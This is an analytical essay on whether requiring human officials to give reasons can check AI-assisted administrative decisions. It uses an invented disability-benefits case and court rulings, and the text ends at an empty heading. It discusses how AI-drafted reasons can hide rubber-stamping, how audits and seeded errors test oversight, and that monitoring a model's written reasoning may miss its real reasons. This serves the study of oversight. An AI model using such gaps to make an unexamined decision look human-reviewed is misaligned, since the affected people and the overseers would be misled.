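# Requiring humans to give reasons as a check on AI decisions

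## What a duty to give reasons is, and which AI decisions it would check

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state why they took a decision. It belongs to administrative law, which governs how public authorities treat people. Most legal systems have some version of the duty, but its scope varies a good deal. Danish officials owe applicants a *begrundelse* and German officials owe them a *Begründung*, as Slosser notes in *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022). British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or fairness in a particular case can impose one, according to Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, in his lecture *AI and Public Law*.

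Some laws and proposals now also use the duty to give reasons as a check on AI decisions. They let an AI system recommend or even make a decision about a person, on condition that a human reviews the result and can give reasons for it. The hope is that someone who has to explain a decision will have to think about it. Whether this works depends partly on what "giving reasons" means in practice, because the phrase covers several different acts.

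In an invented example, a caseworker named Ana must grant or refuse a disability benefits claim from Mr Reed, a roofer with a damaged spine. Her office uses a decision-support system, which is software that recommends an outcome or scores a case for a human who formally decides. The software recommends refusal and flags a seven-month gap in Mr Reed's treatment, which might suggest that his back has improved. But his clinic had announced in a letter, now deep in the file, that it would close for those seven months.

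In July 2026, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims (Robles 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some of the department's employees had found claims-processing technologies producing incorrect information.

### The forms of the duty

The legal duty closest to Ana's case comes from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). In *DI 26530.001 General* (2013), SSA tells its staff that a notice refusing disability benefits in whole or in part must discuss the evidence and state the reasons in understandable language. The notice should be brief, informal and free of technicalities. Under that rule, Ana would have to write something like, "You had no treatment between February and August. We take this as a sign that your back has improved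 enough for desk work." If she grants the claim in full, she doesn't have to explain the decision to Mr Reed, because the statute, as SSA reproduces it, covers only decisions that go at least partly against the claimant.

That letter is for the person affected. Reasons can also go to the file, to a superior or to a court. A file note can be brief ("gap in treatment, no sign of ongoing care") because its purpose is to let a colleague or an auditor retrace her steps, but it does little for Mr Reed unless he can get a copy. A superior mostly wants to know whether she followed office policy, and a court wants to know whether she used her power lawfully. Crown Law, the New Zealand government's legal office, observes that written reasons help the affected parties and the court understand why an official reached an outcome. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of EU law, likewise describes the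 duty as a way to let individuals challenge decisions and courts review them.

It also matters when the reasons are written. Under a reasons-first procedure, the decision-maker writes them before fixing the outcome. Ana would set out what the medical evidence supports and only then choose between "grant" and "refuse". In a stricter version, she would do so before seeing the software's recommendation. After-the-fact reasons are written once the outcome is settled, and may not be what produced it. In a flagrant case, Mr Reed has sued and the office's lawyers try to add reasons to a thin letter months after the decision. Courts are wary of this, though some more than others. The everyday case, in which Ana writes the letter ten minutes after clicking "refuse", is harder to spot because the letter looks just like one written beforehand.

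Computers have helped write reasons for decades. In the disability notices at issue in *Adams v. Califano*, a US case from 1979, the examiner entered a string of codes such as MU50 and MU80, and the computer printed the matching paragraphs. One claimant's notice stated that the evidence in his case "has been thoroughly evaluated". The appeal decision, *Adams v. Harris*, counted about 17 stock paragraphs. Those notices predate the present duty to discuss the evidence, which began to apply in July 1981. AI-drafted reasons are written justifications that an AI system produces and a human issues in their own name. They go well beyond stock paragraphs, because the system can write a new paragraph about Mr Reed's spine and his months without treatment. Such a paragraph is harder to recognise as automated than boilerplate is, and Ana may do no more than sign it.

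A rule can also require reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine. Guidance from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, leans this way. Its *Data Subject Rights* says to train human reviewers, among other things, to have a meaningful explanation when they reject the AI's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends documenting a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. The difference affects how much work each choice takes Ana. Suppose her office combines the American rule on letters with an internal rule that she must justify only disagreement.

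| Software recommends | Ana decides | Must she explain to Mr Reed? | Must she explain to her office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Yes | No |
| Refuse | Grant | No | Yes |
| Grant | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Grant | Grant | No | No |

When the software recommends refusing a benefit, Ana has to write something either way: a letter to the claimant if she agrees, or a note if she overrides it. But if an AI system drafts the letters, agreeing takes almost no effort, while overriding still requires her to write a note ("gap explained by clinic closure, see letter in file"). And if the software wrongly recommends granting a benefit and Ana agrees, nobody writes down any reasons.

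### What can go wrong in the review

Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without forming one's own view of the case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a case study from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions, even though a human entered each one. The example also shows that the same person can properly review some applications and rubber-stamp others.

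Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence that it is wrong. It can affect even careful reviewers. Ana might spend an hour on the file and still read the treatment gap as a recovery because the word "refuse" was at the top of her screen when she began. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. The French data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that decisions also get worse when people reject a system's suggestions on principle.

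If Mr Reed goes to court, the case will probably be a judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. An archived British government guide, *Judicial review*, explains that the court will not replace the official's decision with the one it thinks is correct, and that the public body may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Mr Reed could therefore win his case and still lose his benefit again. Sales adds that British judges in these cases ordinarily hear no oral evidence and rely on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. A judge would be unlikely to question Ana in person, so what she wrote at the time matters a great deal.

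### A human's reasons and a model's explanation

People who ask for an "explanation" of an AI-assisted decision often don't say whether they want a technical explanation or a human's reasons. A technical explanation describes how a model reached its output, and might show that the treatment gap took eleven points off Mr Reed's score. A human's reasons connect the facts of the case to the rule that governs it. For example, the office refuses Mr Reed because the law pays people who cannot work and the evidence suggests that he can do desk work.

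The eleven points do not show Mr Reed whether a gap in treatment is a proper ground for refusing him, and the office cannot tell from Ana's letter whether its software penalises every patient whose clinic has closed. Slosser argues that the law has only ever required the legal kind of explanation. Nobody asks an official to describe the architecture of her brain or to list the weight she gave each criterion. On this view, the citizen is protected by being able to challenge the decision against its legal basis, and AI-assisted decisions should meet the same standard as human ones, "no more, no less".

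This is persuasive as an account of what the law requires, but it raises a difficulty that Slosser partly concedes. Adopting the human standard means accepting the reasons people give today as good enough, and Slosser describes an ordinary refusal as boilerplate followed by vague language about unmet criteria. A legal reason has to justify an outcome but need not report what caused it, so Ana could write a sound justification for a refusal she had accepted without reading.

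Technical explanations do not reliably fill this gap. The EDPS warns that they tend to clarify routine cases and may leave a model's blind spots hidden, so a coherent explanation can make a flawed system seem credible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the available methods, including monitoring the reasoning steps a model writes out before answering, are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons for its outputs. AI-drafted reasons read like Ana's legal reasoning but may not be hers, and they also may not match what led the software to recommend refusal.

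### Three arrangements

How much a duty to give reasons could check depends on how the office divides the work between Ana and the machine.

Ana may decide with a machine's recommendation in front of her, as in the example so far. Formally, she decides the outcome and writes the reasons. The EDPS cautions that the recommendation already contains smaller judgments, such as which data are relevant, so part of the decision has been made before the human gets involved. If the software had shown Ana a summary that left out the clinic's letter, she might have written careful reasons about an incomplete case.

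Ana may instead sign a decision and reasons that an AI system has drafted. Austrian law requires an authorised person to approve and sign written decisions, including those that AI generates. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls that signature "merely formal", though it does identify somebody who is responsible. Slosser proposes a more demanding version, in which a human and a machine each draft a decision on the same case and a senior civil servant finalises the more convincing one without knowing which draft is the machine's. That official at least has to compare two texts, whereas Ana can sign her single draft without comparing it with anything.

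In the last arrangement, a human approves some or all of the steps taken by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. Mr Reed's claim might go to an agent that requests his hospital records, sends him a form, and closes the claim if he doesn't answer within two weeks. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", without whom no decision goes through, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Ana is in the loop for the steps that wait for her click and at best on the loop for the others. The paper points out that a supervisor who is really able to monitor may provide better oversight than someone who approves everything with little scrutiny.

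Agents also make it unclear which decisions the duty should cover. American law requires reasons when the office refuses Mr Reed's claim. But the refusal may have resulted from an earlier choice about which hospital to write to, and a rule about refusal letters does not obviously require anyone to justify that choice. An office could make Ana write a reason for each approval, but with forty approvals a day, she might well write "appropriate next step" every time.

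### Two rival claims

Supporters of such duties say that having to give reasons keeps human judgment in the decision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that legal reason-giving could be a blueprint for overseeing AI systems that humans cannot understand, because it makes oversight easier and respects people as rational beings. On this view, Ana finds the clinic's letter because she cannot write a convincing refusal without going through the file.

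The opposing claim is that the duty hides the absence of human judgment. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that AI developers offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance while too few people examine what that oversight consists of. If that is right, a well-written letter with Ana's signature makes matters worse, because it persuades Mr Reed, and perhaps a judge, that a person weighed his case.

One letter cannot settle this, because it would read well if either claim were true. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists things an organisation could measure instead, including the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a reviewer who overrides one case in fifty may not be paying attention or may be working with excellent software, and one who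 overrides half may just be prejudiced against computers.

Seeding errors is a more telling test. The office places recommendations it knows are wrong among real ones and checks whether reviewers catch them. If caseworkers who must write reasons catch clearly more of these errors than caseworkers who only click, that supports the claim that the duty keeps judgment in the decision. Catching no more, and writing fluent reasons for the errors they miss, would support the claim that the duty hides a lack of judgment. The EDPS checklist also suggests auditing a sample of the logs and having reviewers decide some cases without the system, which would show whether Ana can still reach a view of her own. An auditor could look in the logs for facts that the recommendation left out, such as the closed clinic. If Ana mentions it in reasons she wrote herself, she almost certainly opened the file, but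 a mention in an AI draft would show only that the software had processed it.

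## Why having to give reasons might restrain a decision, and why it might not

Lawyers defended the duty to give reasons long before any office had decision-support software. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) lists three benefits. Reasons make a decision more legitimate by showing that it is lawful, and they make an appeal easier to decide. Having to write them also leads officials to test the facts against the law more carefully. Other scholars add that a reason constrains its author in later cases, and that officials owe an explanation to the people they rule against. Each of these effects depends on a person doing something specific, and AI-drafted reasons disrupt some of them much more than others.

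### What a person has to do for reasons to work

The most common hope is that having to write reasons will make Ana think, and so send her back to the file that holds the clinic's letter. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, reports in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that judges talk about judgments that "will not write", meaning that the result looked right until the judge tried to set out the argument for it. For this to happen to Ana, she has to compose the argument herself, work from the file and not from the software's summary of it, and be free to change the outcome when the argument fails. If she has to find a supervisor to reverse a recommendation, she will probably just make the argument vaguer.

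Writing more does not necessarily make a decision-maker think more. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, an article about American appeal courts, concludes that long, rote or tedious writing may harm decision-making, and that a short opinion that responds to the parties can be better than a longer one built from a template. John Kralik, a retired judge, argues in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026) that judges may use AI, but must read the key pleadings and evidence themselves and write the essential parts of the decision.

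Schauer first argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that giving a reason constrains later decisions, because a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on other days with the same forecast. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on selling contraceptives because it restricted privacy, lawyers could invoke the right to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on it, so whoever gave it has to follow it next time or explain what is different. Ana might hesitate to write that seven months without treatment shows recovery if she notices that she would be taking a position on every claimant with a seven-month gap, including the one next week who spent those months on a waiting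 list.

Courts do break the commitments their reasons create. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against racially restrictive property covenants, reasoning that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it. It was later unwilling to apply that reasoning to every will, contract or trespass claim. A caseworker like Ana is under much less pressure to be consistent, since nobody cites her letters. Her reasons can constrain her later decisions only if she remembers them or her office stores and compares them. An AI system might well draft letters more consistently than she does, but she could then commit herself to a general rule she had never considered.

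Reasons also give a supervisor or a court something to test. To make that possible, Ana has to state grounds specific enough to be wrong. They also have to be the grounds she acted on, or the reviewer will be testing an argument that played no part in the decision. Somebody with the power to change the outcome then has to read them. Nevada's employment department planned to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits for human referees to approve. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes experts' warning that a court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, so a mistake that a referee approved without checking might stand.

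Another argument for requiring reasons does not depend on their improving decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, treat adequate reasons as part of respecting a person's agency. They quote the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". To show Mr Reed this kind of respect, Ana has to answer the argument he made. A fluent letter that never mentions his clinic doesn't show him that respect, even if she is right about his back.

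### Reasons for a settled outcome

The phrase "will not write" also counts against the people who like to quote it, because a judge who finds that a judgment won't write had settled on it before she started writing. The Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, said that judges see a preferred outcome in a flash and then look for law to support it. Schauer takes the phrase as a sign that mainstream judges accept much of this account.

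Having to write reasons can still stop a bad decision, but only one so bad that a trained person can't find a respectable argument for it. Someone with a thick medical file to draw on can find one for most decisions. A language model can find one faster, so it may easily write reasons for a decision that a judge would have been unable to justify in writing.

Courtney Cox, a law professor, argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that even honest judges with good reasons often fail to give explanations that match how they reached their decisions. She is answering the common claim that humans can give such explanations and machines cannot. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, which she calls normative uncertainty, and a rational response to that uncertainty tends not to show up in the opinion.

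Something similar could happen in Ana's office. Suppose she thinks it slightly more likely than not that the rules let her treat the gap as recovery. She grants the benefit anyway, because a mistaken refusal would take away the income of a man who cannot work, while a mistaken grant would cost the office a modest sum. She will write "gap does not show recovery" in her note, since the form has no space for "it probably does, but I'm not sure enough to risk it". The note doesn't explain her decision, even though her actual reason was not disreputable.

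In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to the people who operate them. When Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the system, although the department's leaders had chosen to adopt it. A duty to give reasons could make this problem worse, because a vendor could use a letter signed by Ana to blame her for the decision.

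Green lists written justification for overrides, with a supervisor's approval, among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, so he has not shown that written reasons fail. He proposes that the agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before switching it on. This is also a duty to give reasons, but it falls on the people who chose the software. They can ask for its error rates, whereas Ana sees one file at a time.

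### When a rubber stamp makes sense

Green and most other critics assume that rubber-stamping is bad, but Adam Samaha, a law professor, thinks the objections to it are weaker than its reputation suggests. In "Rubber Stamps" (2025), whose abstract appears in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he argues that it can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost, or serve as a second-best response to overwork.

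Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, distinguishes formal authority, which belongs to whoever signs a decision, from actual power, which belongs to whoever does the work and in effect decides. An office that openly delegates a decision gives up both, while one that rubber-stamps it gives up only the power. In the abstract, rubber-stamping compares badly with the alternatives, because signing takes effort, adds little to the quality of the decision, and leaves outsiders guessing what the signer thought. But officials with too many cases cannot examine them all, and Samaha thinks it can be rational for them to oversee low-priority decisions by rubber-stamping them.

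The average US Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, more than two every working day, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argues in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) that overworked courts are a greater concern than AI drafting.

This is a good argument for triage, in which an office works out which cases deserve someone's time. It does less to justify deciding Mr Reed's claim with little scrutiny, since the claim may be routine to the office but determines whether he has an income. The argument also suggests a drawback that supporters of the duty tend to overlook. If Ana must write reasons in every case, she may spread her attention evenly and thinly when she would do better to concentrate on the difficult files.

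According to Samaha, the most effective remedies for rubber-stamping tend to be the most burdensome. These include live explanations and "thoughtfulness audits" that check whether officials really considered a case. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods take little effort but have limited effects. He also argues that machines that write reasons make rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop.

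### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, thinks that an official who saves effort in this way has neglected her duty. He accepts that some decisions need little explanation, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, or a decision on an online application for a fishing licence, provided that the applicant can appeal to a person. In most other cases, he argues, the responsible official has to think about the matter herself. He draws on Australian judgments that required a minister to consider what people had submitted and not just a summary of it. A minister with more than 700 pages of submissions need not read every page, but must consider the core arguments. If there are too many cases for that, the state may need more decision-makers.

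The obvious objection is that judges have always had clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while generative AI merely predicts the next token, or fragment of text. This is the weaker part of his case, because how a model produces text does not settle whether its legal analysis is good, and his distinction will look odder as the analysis improves. His stronger argument is that the comparison is irrelevant, because a clerk's memo doesn't fulfill the judge's duty either.

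Colin Birss, a British appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph in his judgment. According to Avery (2026) in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, he already knew the answer because he had been about to write the same paragraph himself. He therefore delegated only the typing. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that an American judge named Goddard uses AI for some initial drafts. This is a harder case, because a judge can ask for a draft before or after making up her mind, and the finished order might look the same. Ana delegates much more than Birss did if she reads the draft refusal before the file.

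Olsen and colleagues hold explanations of AI-assisted decisions to the same standard as explanations of human ones, as Slosser does in his later work. They argue that anything stricter would be a new legal requirement with no basis in current law. They don't think adding a human is enough, because the duty to explain is the stronger requirement. Their proposed check would allow algorithmic decisions only where a caseworker cannot immediately tell them apart from human ones. The work of the Realists and Cox supports using the human standard, because it is hard to insist that software disclose the true causes of its output when judges don't disclose the true causes of their decisions.

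But this kind of check examines only the finished decision, and one benefit that Olsen and colleagues claim for the duty to give reasons comes before the decision is finished. A good letter can show that a refusal is lawful, and help an appeal court, whoever drafted it. But writing the letter can't have made Ana test the facts more carefully if she had no part in it. Pasquale would object to a letter produced without her even if every word were correct, whereas on the equal-standard view it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

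### What AI drafting does to reasons as evidence

Applying one standard to both kinds of letter poses a practical problem, because a good letter is some evidence that Ana read the file if she wrote it herself, but not if an AI drafted it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much is lost. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose officials truly review half of all decisions and rubber-stamp the other half. Adequate reasons appear in 95% of the reviewed cases and 30% of the rubber-stamped ones. An auditor who sees adequate reasons can then work out the chance that someone reviewed the case:

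(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.625 = 0.76

The letter has raised her estimate from 50% to 76%. Now suppose AI drafts the reasons and they are adequate 95% of the time in both groups. The calculation becomes 0.475 ÷ 0.95, which is 0.50, so reading the letter has told her nothing. For 1,000 decisions, the figures look like this:

| | Officials write the reasons | AI drafts the reasons |
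|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, adequate reasons | 475 | 475 |
| Rubber-stamped, adequate reasons | 150 | 475 |
| Chance of real review if reasons are adequate | 76% | 50% |
| Reviewed, inadequate reasons | 25 | 25 |
| Rubber-stamped, inadequate reasons | 350 | 25 |
| Chance of real review if reasons are inadequate | 7% | 50% |

When AI drafts the letters, the auditor can no longer use either good or bad ones as evidence of whether an official looked at the case. When officials write their own letters, she can pull out the 375 inadequate ones and expect nearly all of them to be rubber stamps. With AI drafts, only 50 letters are inadequate, and they are no more likely than the others to come from an official who didn't look.

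Better drafting would not help, because the evidence comes from the gap between the two rates. AI drafting might also change how many cases officials review. They could spend the time they save reading files, or they could get used to signing letters without reading the files. If the share of reviewed cases fell from 50% to 20%, an auditor who relied on the letters would not notice, because they would look just as good as before.

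An office can recover some evidence of review by asking for something that is hard to produce without having reviewed the case, which is the appeal of Samaha's live explanations. A supervisor might take the draft away and ask Ana why Mr Reed went seven months without treatment, though this would take up the supervisor's afternoon. If 90% of officials who had reviewed a case could answer such a question, and 20% of those who hadn't, a correct answer would raise the chance that Ana had reviewed the case from 50% to 82%.

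### When the software is better than its reviewer

Review gets harder as systems become more capable. Their errors are rarer, so Ana has less practice at finding them and less reason to expect one. The remaining errors are also harder to detect, because the crude ones are gone and the rest come with better justifications. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, then ask the staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. The staff may also get worse at checking. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a study in which one judge worried about "cognitive atrophy" when people hand their work to generative AI.

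Even a reviewer whose judgment stays just as good can begin to do harm as the software improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana overrides 60% of the software's errors and also, by mistake, 5% of its correct recommendations. If the software gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, she fixes 60 and spoils 45, which is a modest gain. If it gets only 10 wrong, she fixes 6 and spoils about 50. Once the software's error rate falls below roughly 7.7%, the office would make fewer mistakes if she signed everything.

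Deferring to a more accurate system can therefore be right, and an official who nearly always agrees with it doesn't necessarily have automation bias. But deference is hard to reconcile with a duty to give reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi distinguish first-order reasons, which directly justify a decision, from second-order reasons, which bear on whether to act on a first-order reason. If Ana refuses because the software recommends refusal and is right more often than she is, her real reason is a second-order one. Sarid and Ben-Zvi allow that second-order reasons can sometimes satisfy the duty. However, a rule that makes her discuss the medical evidence in her letter requires her to write a first-order justification that she didn't act on.

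The argument for deference depends heavily on what "accurate" means. Cox objects that people who ask only for the better decision, whether human or machine, assume that somebody already knows what "better" means. If a developer trains the software to match past decisions, it will score well by repeating them, including any habit of treating a clinic's closure as evidence that a patient has recovered. Avery raises a separate doubt, which is that the authority of law may depend on human participation and deliberation. People are content to call an operation surgery if it meets the criteria for good surgery, whether a human or a robot performed it, but law may be different. Avery leaves the question open, and a lower error rate would not answer it.

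Ana can also be useful without being better than the software at judging back problems. In the invented numbers, her bad overrides come from second-guessing the software on evidence it already has. If she rings Mr Reed and learns something that isn't in the file, she has evidence the software lacked, so its record on complete files is no reason to ignore her.

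## What courts ask of stated reasons

Judges probably read official reasons more critically than anyone else, so their rulings are good evidence of what a duty to give reasons can reveal. They would find neglect hardest to detect in a letter that looks careful. Suppose an AI system drafts a fluent refusal letter to Mr Reed that discusses his medical records and applies the right rule, and Ana signs it without reading it. The letter would pass most of the tests that courts apply to reasons. A court would need other evidence to find out how the decision was made, and Mr Reed may struggle to get it.

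### Reasons that arrive late

In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, approved a plan to reorganise a utility company, but required the company's managers to give up shares they had bought while the plan was pending. The Commission thought that earlier court decisions on the duties of trustees forbade such purchases. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that they did not. The Commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on the agency's long experience of reorganisations, but the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had given when it acted. Congress had entrusted the judgment to the Commission, so judges could not supply one that the Commission had never made.

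The managers gained little from their victory, because the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as Justice Murphy wrote in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* when the case came back in 1947. This time the Court upheld the order.

English judges are also wary of after-the-fact reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family who had left Greece asked the council for housing. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied that they had suffered the harassment they described. When they sued, the housing officer gave a different reason in a sworn statement, saying that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. It said officials may use later evidence to clarify their reasons, but only rarely to replace them.

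These rules work because an official tends to write the first letter in a hurry and a lawyer writes the later version with care, so a judge can learn from the differences. An AI system can produce the lawyer's version on the first day. Mr Reed's letter would bear the right date and already contain the office's best argument, so it would easily pass *Chenery* and *Ermakov*. It fits less well with the idea behind *Chenery* that the agency should exercise some judgment of its own. If a court found fault with the letter, the office could have a revised rationale within hours.

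### When officials owe reasons

British courts have had to decide when fairness requires reasons that no statute demands. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set their minimum time in prison. Judges recommended a period and the minister could change it, but the prisoners could see neither the recommendation nor the reasons for any change. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that they were entitled to both. Without reasons, a prisoner could not tell whether the minister had made a mistake that a court could correct.

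The leading modern case is *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (Lord Carnwath, 2017), which concerned a proposal that included 521 homes in a protected valley. In a report of some 135 pages, Dover's planning officers recommended approval if the developer cut the number to 365 and spared the most exposed land. The councillors approved all 521. A statute required reasons, but the UK Supreme Court held that fairness could have required them too, because the councillors had overridden their officers and approved a major departure from an important policy despite strong public opposition.

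Both rulings put the burden of explanation mainly on people who reject a recommendation. Lord Justice Laws, who heard the Dover case in the Court of Appeal, said that councillors who disagree with their officers must engage with the officers' reasoning "if but briefly", according to Out-Law News. But a court may take councillors who agree to have adopted the officers' report, as Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court rejects appeal by council over reasons for planning decision* notes of an earlier case, *Richardson*.

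Letting a decision-maker adopt a recommender's reasons makes sense when the recommendation comes from planning officers who have studied the valley and put their names to a report. If courts extended this to software, Ana could acquire a full set of reasons just by agreeing with the machine. None of these cases involved software, and a judge might well refuse to treat its output like a colleague's report. But an office that wanted to defend unread letters would surely cite these cases.

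### What makes reasons adequate

English courts take their standard from *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), which upheld a planning inspector's reasons for letting a Romany woman in poor health keep her mobile home on land protected from most building. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and must show what the decision-maker concluded on the main disputed issues. They can be brief and need not mention every consideration. Someone who challenges them must show both that they were inadequate and that the inadequacy caused substantial prejudice.

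The Dover councillors' minutes left it unclear why they had rejected the officers' views on damage to the landscape and on whether a smaller scheme would be viable. HSF Kramer's *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018) explains that this defect affected the core of the justification for the permission, so the only appropriate remedy was to quash the permission.

The American equivalent comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Rulemaking and Agency Discretionary Policy Determinations* reproduces. A federal agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It had expected airbags in 60% of cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts. The Supreme Court pointed out that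 doubts about the belts did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency had apparently not considered requiring. An agency must satisfactorily explain how the facts it found support its choice, and its decision will normally fail if it ignored an important aspect of the problem. Courts will accept an unclear explanation if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached its conclusion.

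Canadian courts require reasons to respond more closely to the person affected. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, relying on an analyst's report that the courts treated as the reasons for the decision. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the report did not address strong legal arguments against cancellation, and restored his citizenship. The court held that reasons must follow a coherent line of analysis that the facts and the law can support, and must say more when the stakes for the person are high. They must also respond meaningfully to that person's central arguments. If they don't, a court may doubt whether the decision-maker noticed those arguments.

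Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration, along with access to one's file, but it applies to the EU's own institutions and agencies, so it would not directly bind a national benefits office. The Court of Justice asks whether a statement of reasons shows the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand it and for judges to review it, and treats the correctness of the reasons as a separate question. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that this duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several matters unclear.

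All of these tests examine the written reasons, and language models are good at producing text that meets a known standard. If the AI draft ignores the clinic's letter, Mr Reed has a strong case under *State Farm* or *Vavilov*. But a system that has processed the whole file will probably mention the letter and give a reason to discount it: "The closure explains why you stopped attending this clinic, but not why you did not seek treatment elsewhere." That reason is respectable on paper, but if Ana had rung Mr Reed, she would have learned that the next clinic was ninety miles away.

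Software can also check a draft for defects that lose cases. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) describe a tool at the US Social Security Administration that flags errors in administrative judges' draft decisions, which may prevent costly appeals and reversals. The tool is sensible, and some of the errors it catches would have hurt claimants, but it also lets an office correct the text without reconsidering the case.

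### Boilerplate

Courts do not object to standard paragraphs as such. In *Adams v. Harris*, a federal appeals court accepted the coded disability notices, at a time when claimants could still have their cases reviewed afresh. Standard wording is reasonable for routine issues, and it may be clearer than what a tired caseworker would write.

Template language is inadequate when it replaces specific reasons. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), a federal appeals court considered a template used in many American disability decisions. Judges used it to dismiss a claimant's account of their symptoms to the extent that it conflicted with the judge's assessment of how much work the claimant could do. Judge Richard Posner objected that this was backwards, in effect reasoning from the outcome, because that assessment should depend partly on whether the claimant's account is credible. The same court later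 let other decisions stand despite the template, because the judges in those cases had also given specific reasons.

American courts treat agencies' policy decisions in much the same way. According to *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, an agency must show the court why it rejected an alternative, not merely announce that it considered and rejected it. The Supreme Court relied on this duty in 2020 when it struck down the Trump administration's attempt to end a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. The administration had explained why it wanted to withdraw benefits such as work permits, but had not considered keeping the protection from deportation.

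These rulings offer little protection against an AI system that makes the same bad argument to many claimants but words it differently each time. Someone who compared the decision letters might notice the pattern, but a judge usually sees only one claimant's letter.

The EU's highest court dealt more directly with this problem in *Commission v Kadi* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a UN committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU had passed on the committee's reasons to him, and the Court accepted that most of them were specific enough for him to answer. He still won, because the EU authorities produced no evidence to support the reasons. A court that checks facts like this could help Mr Reed even if it never found out whether Ana read his file. It would compare the claim that he had recovered with the medical evidence, so how well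 the reasons were written would matter much less. In an ordinary benefits case, though, a reviewing court may defer to the office on the facts.

### Whether the reasons were the real ones

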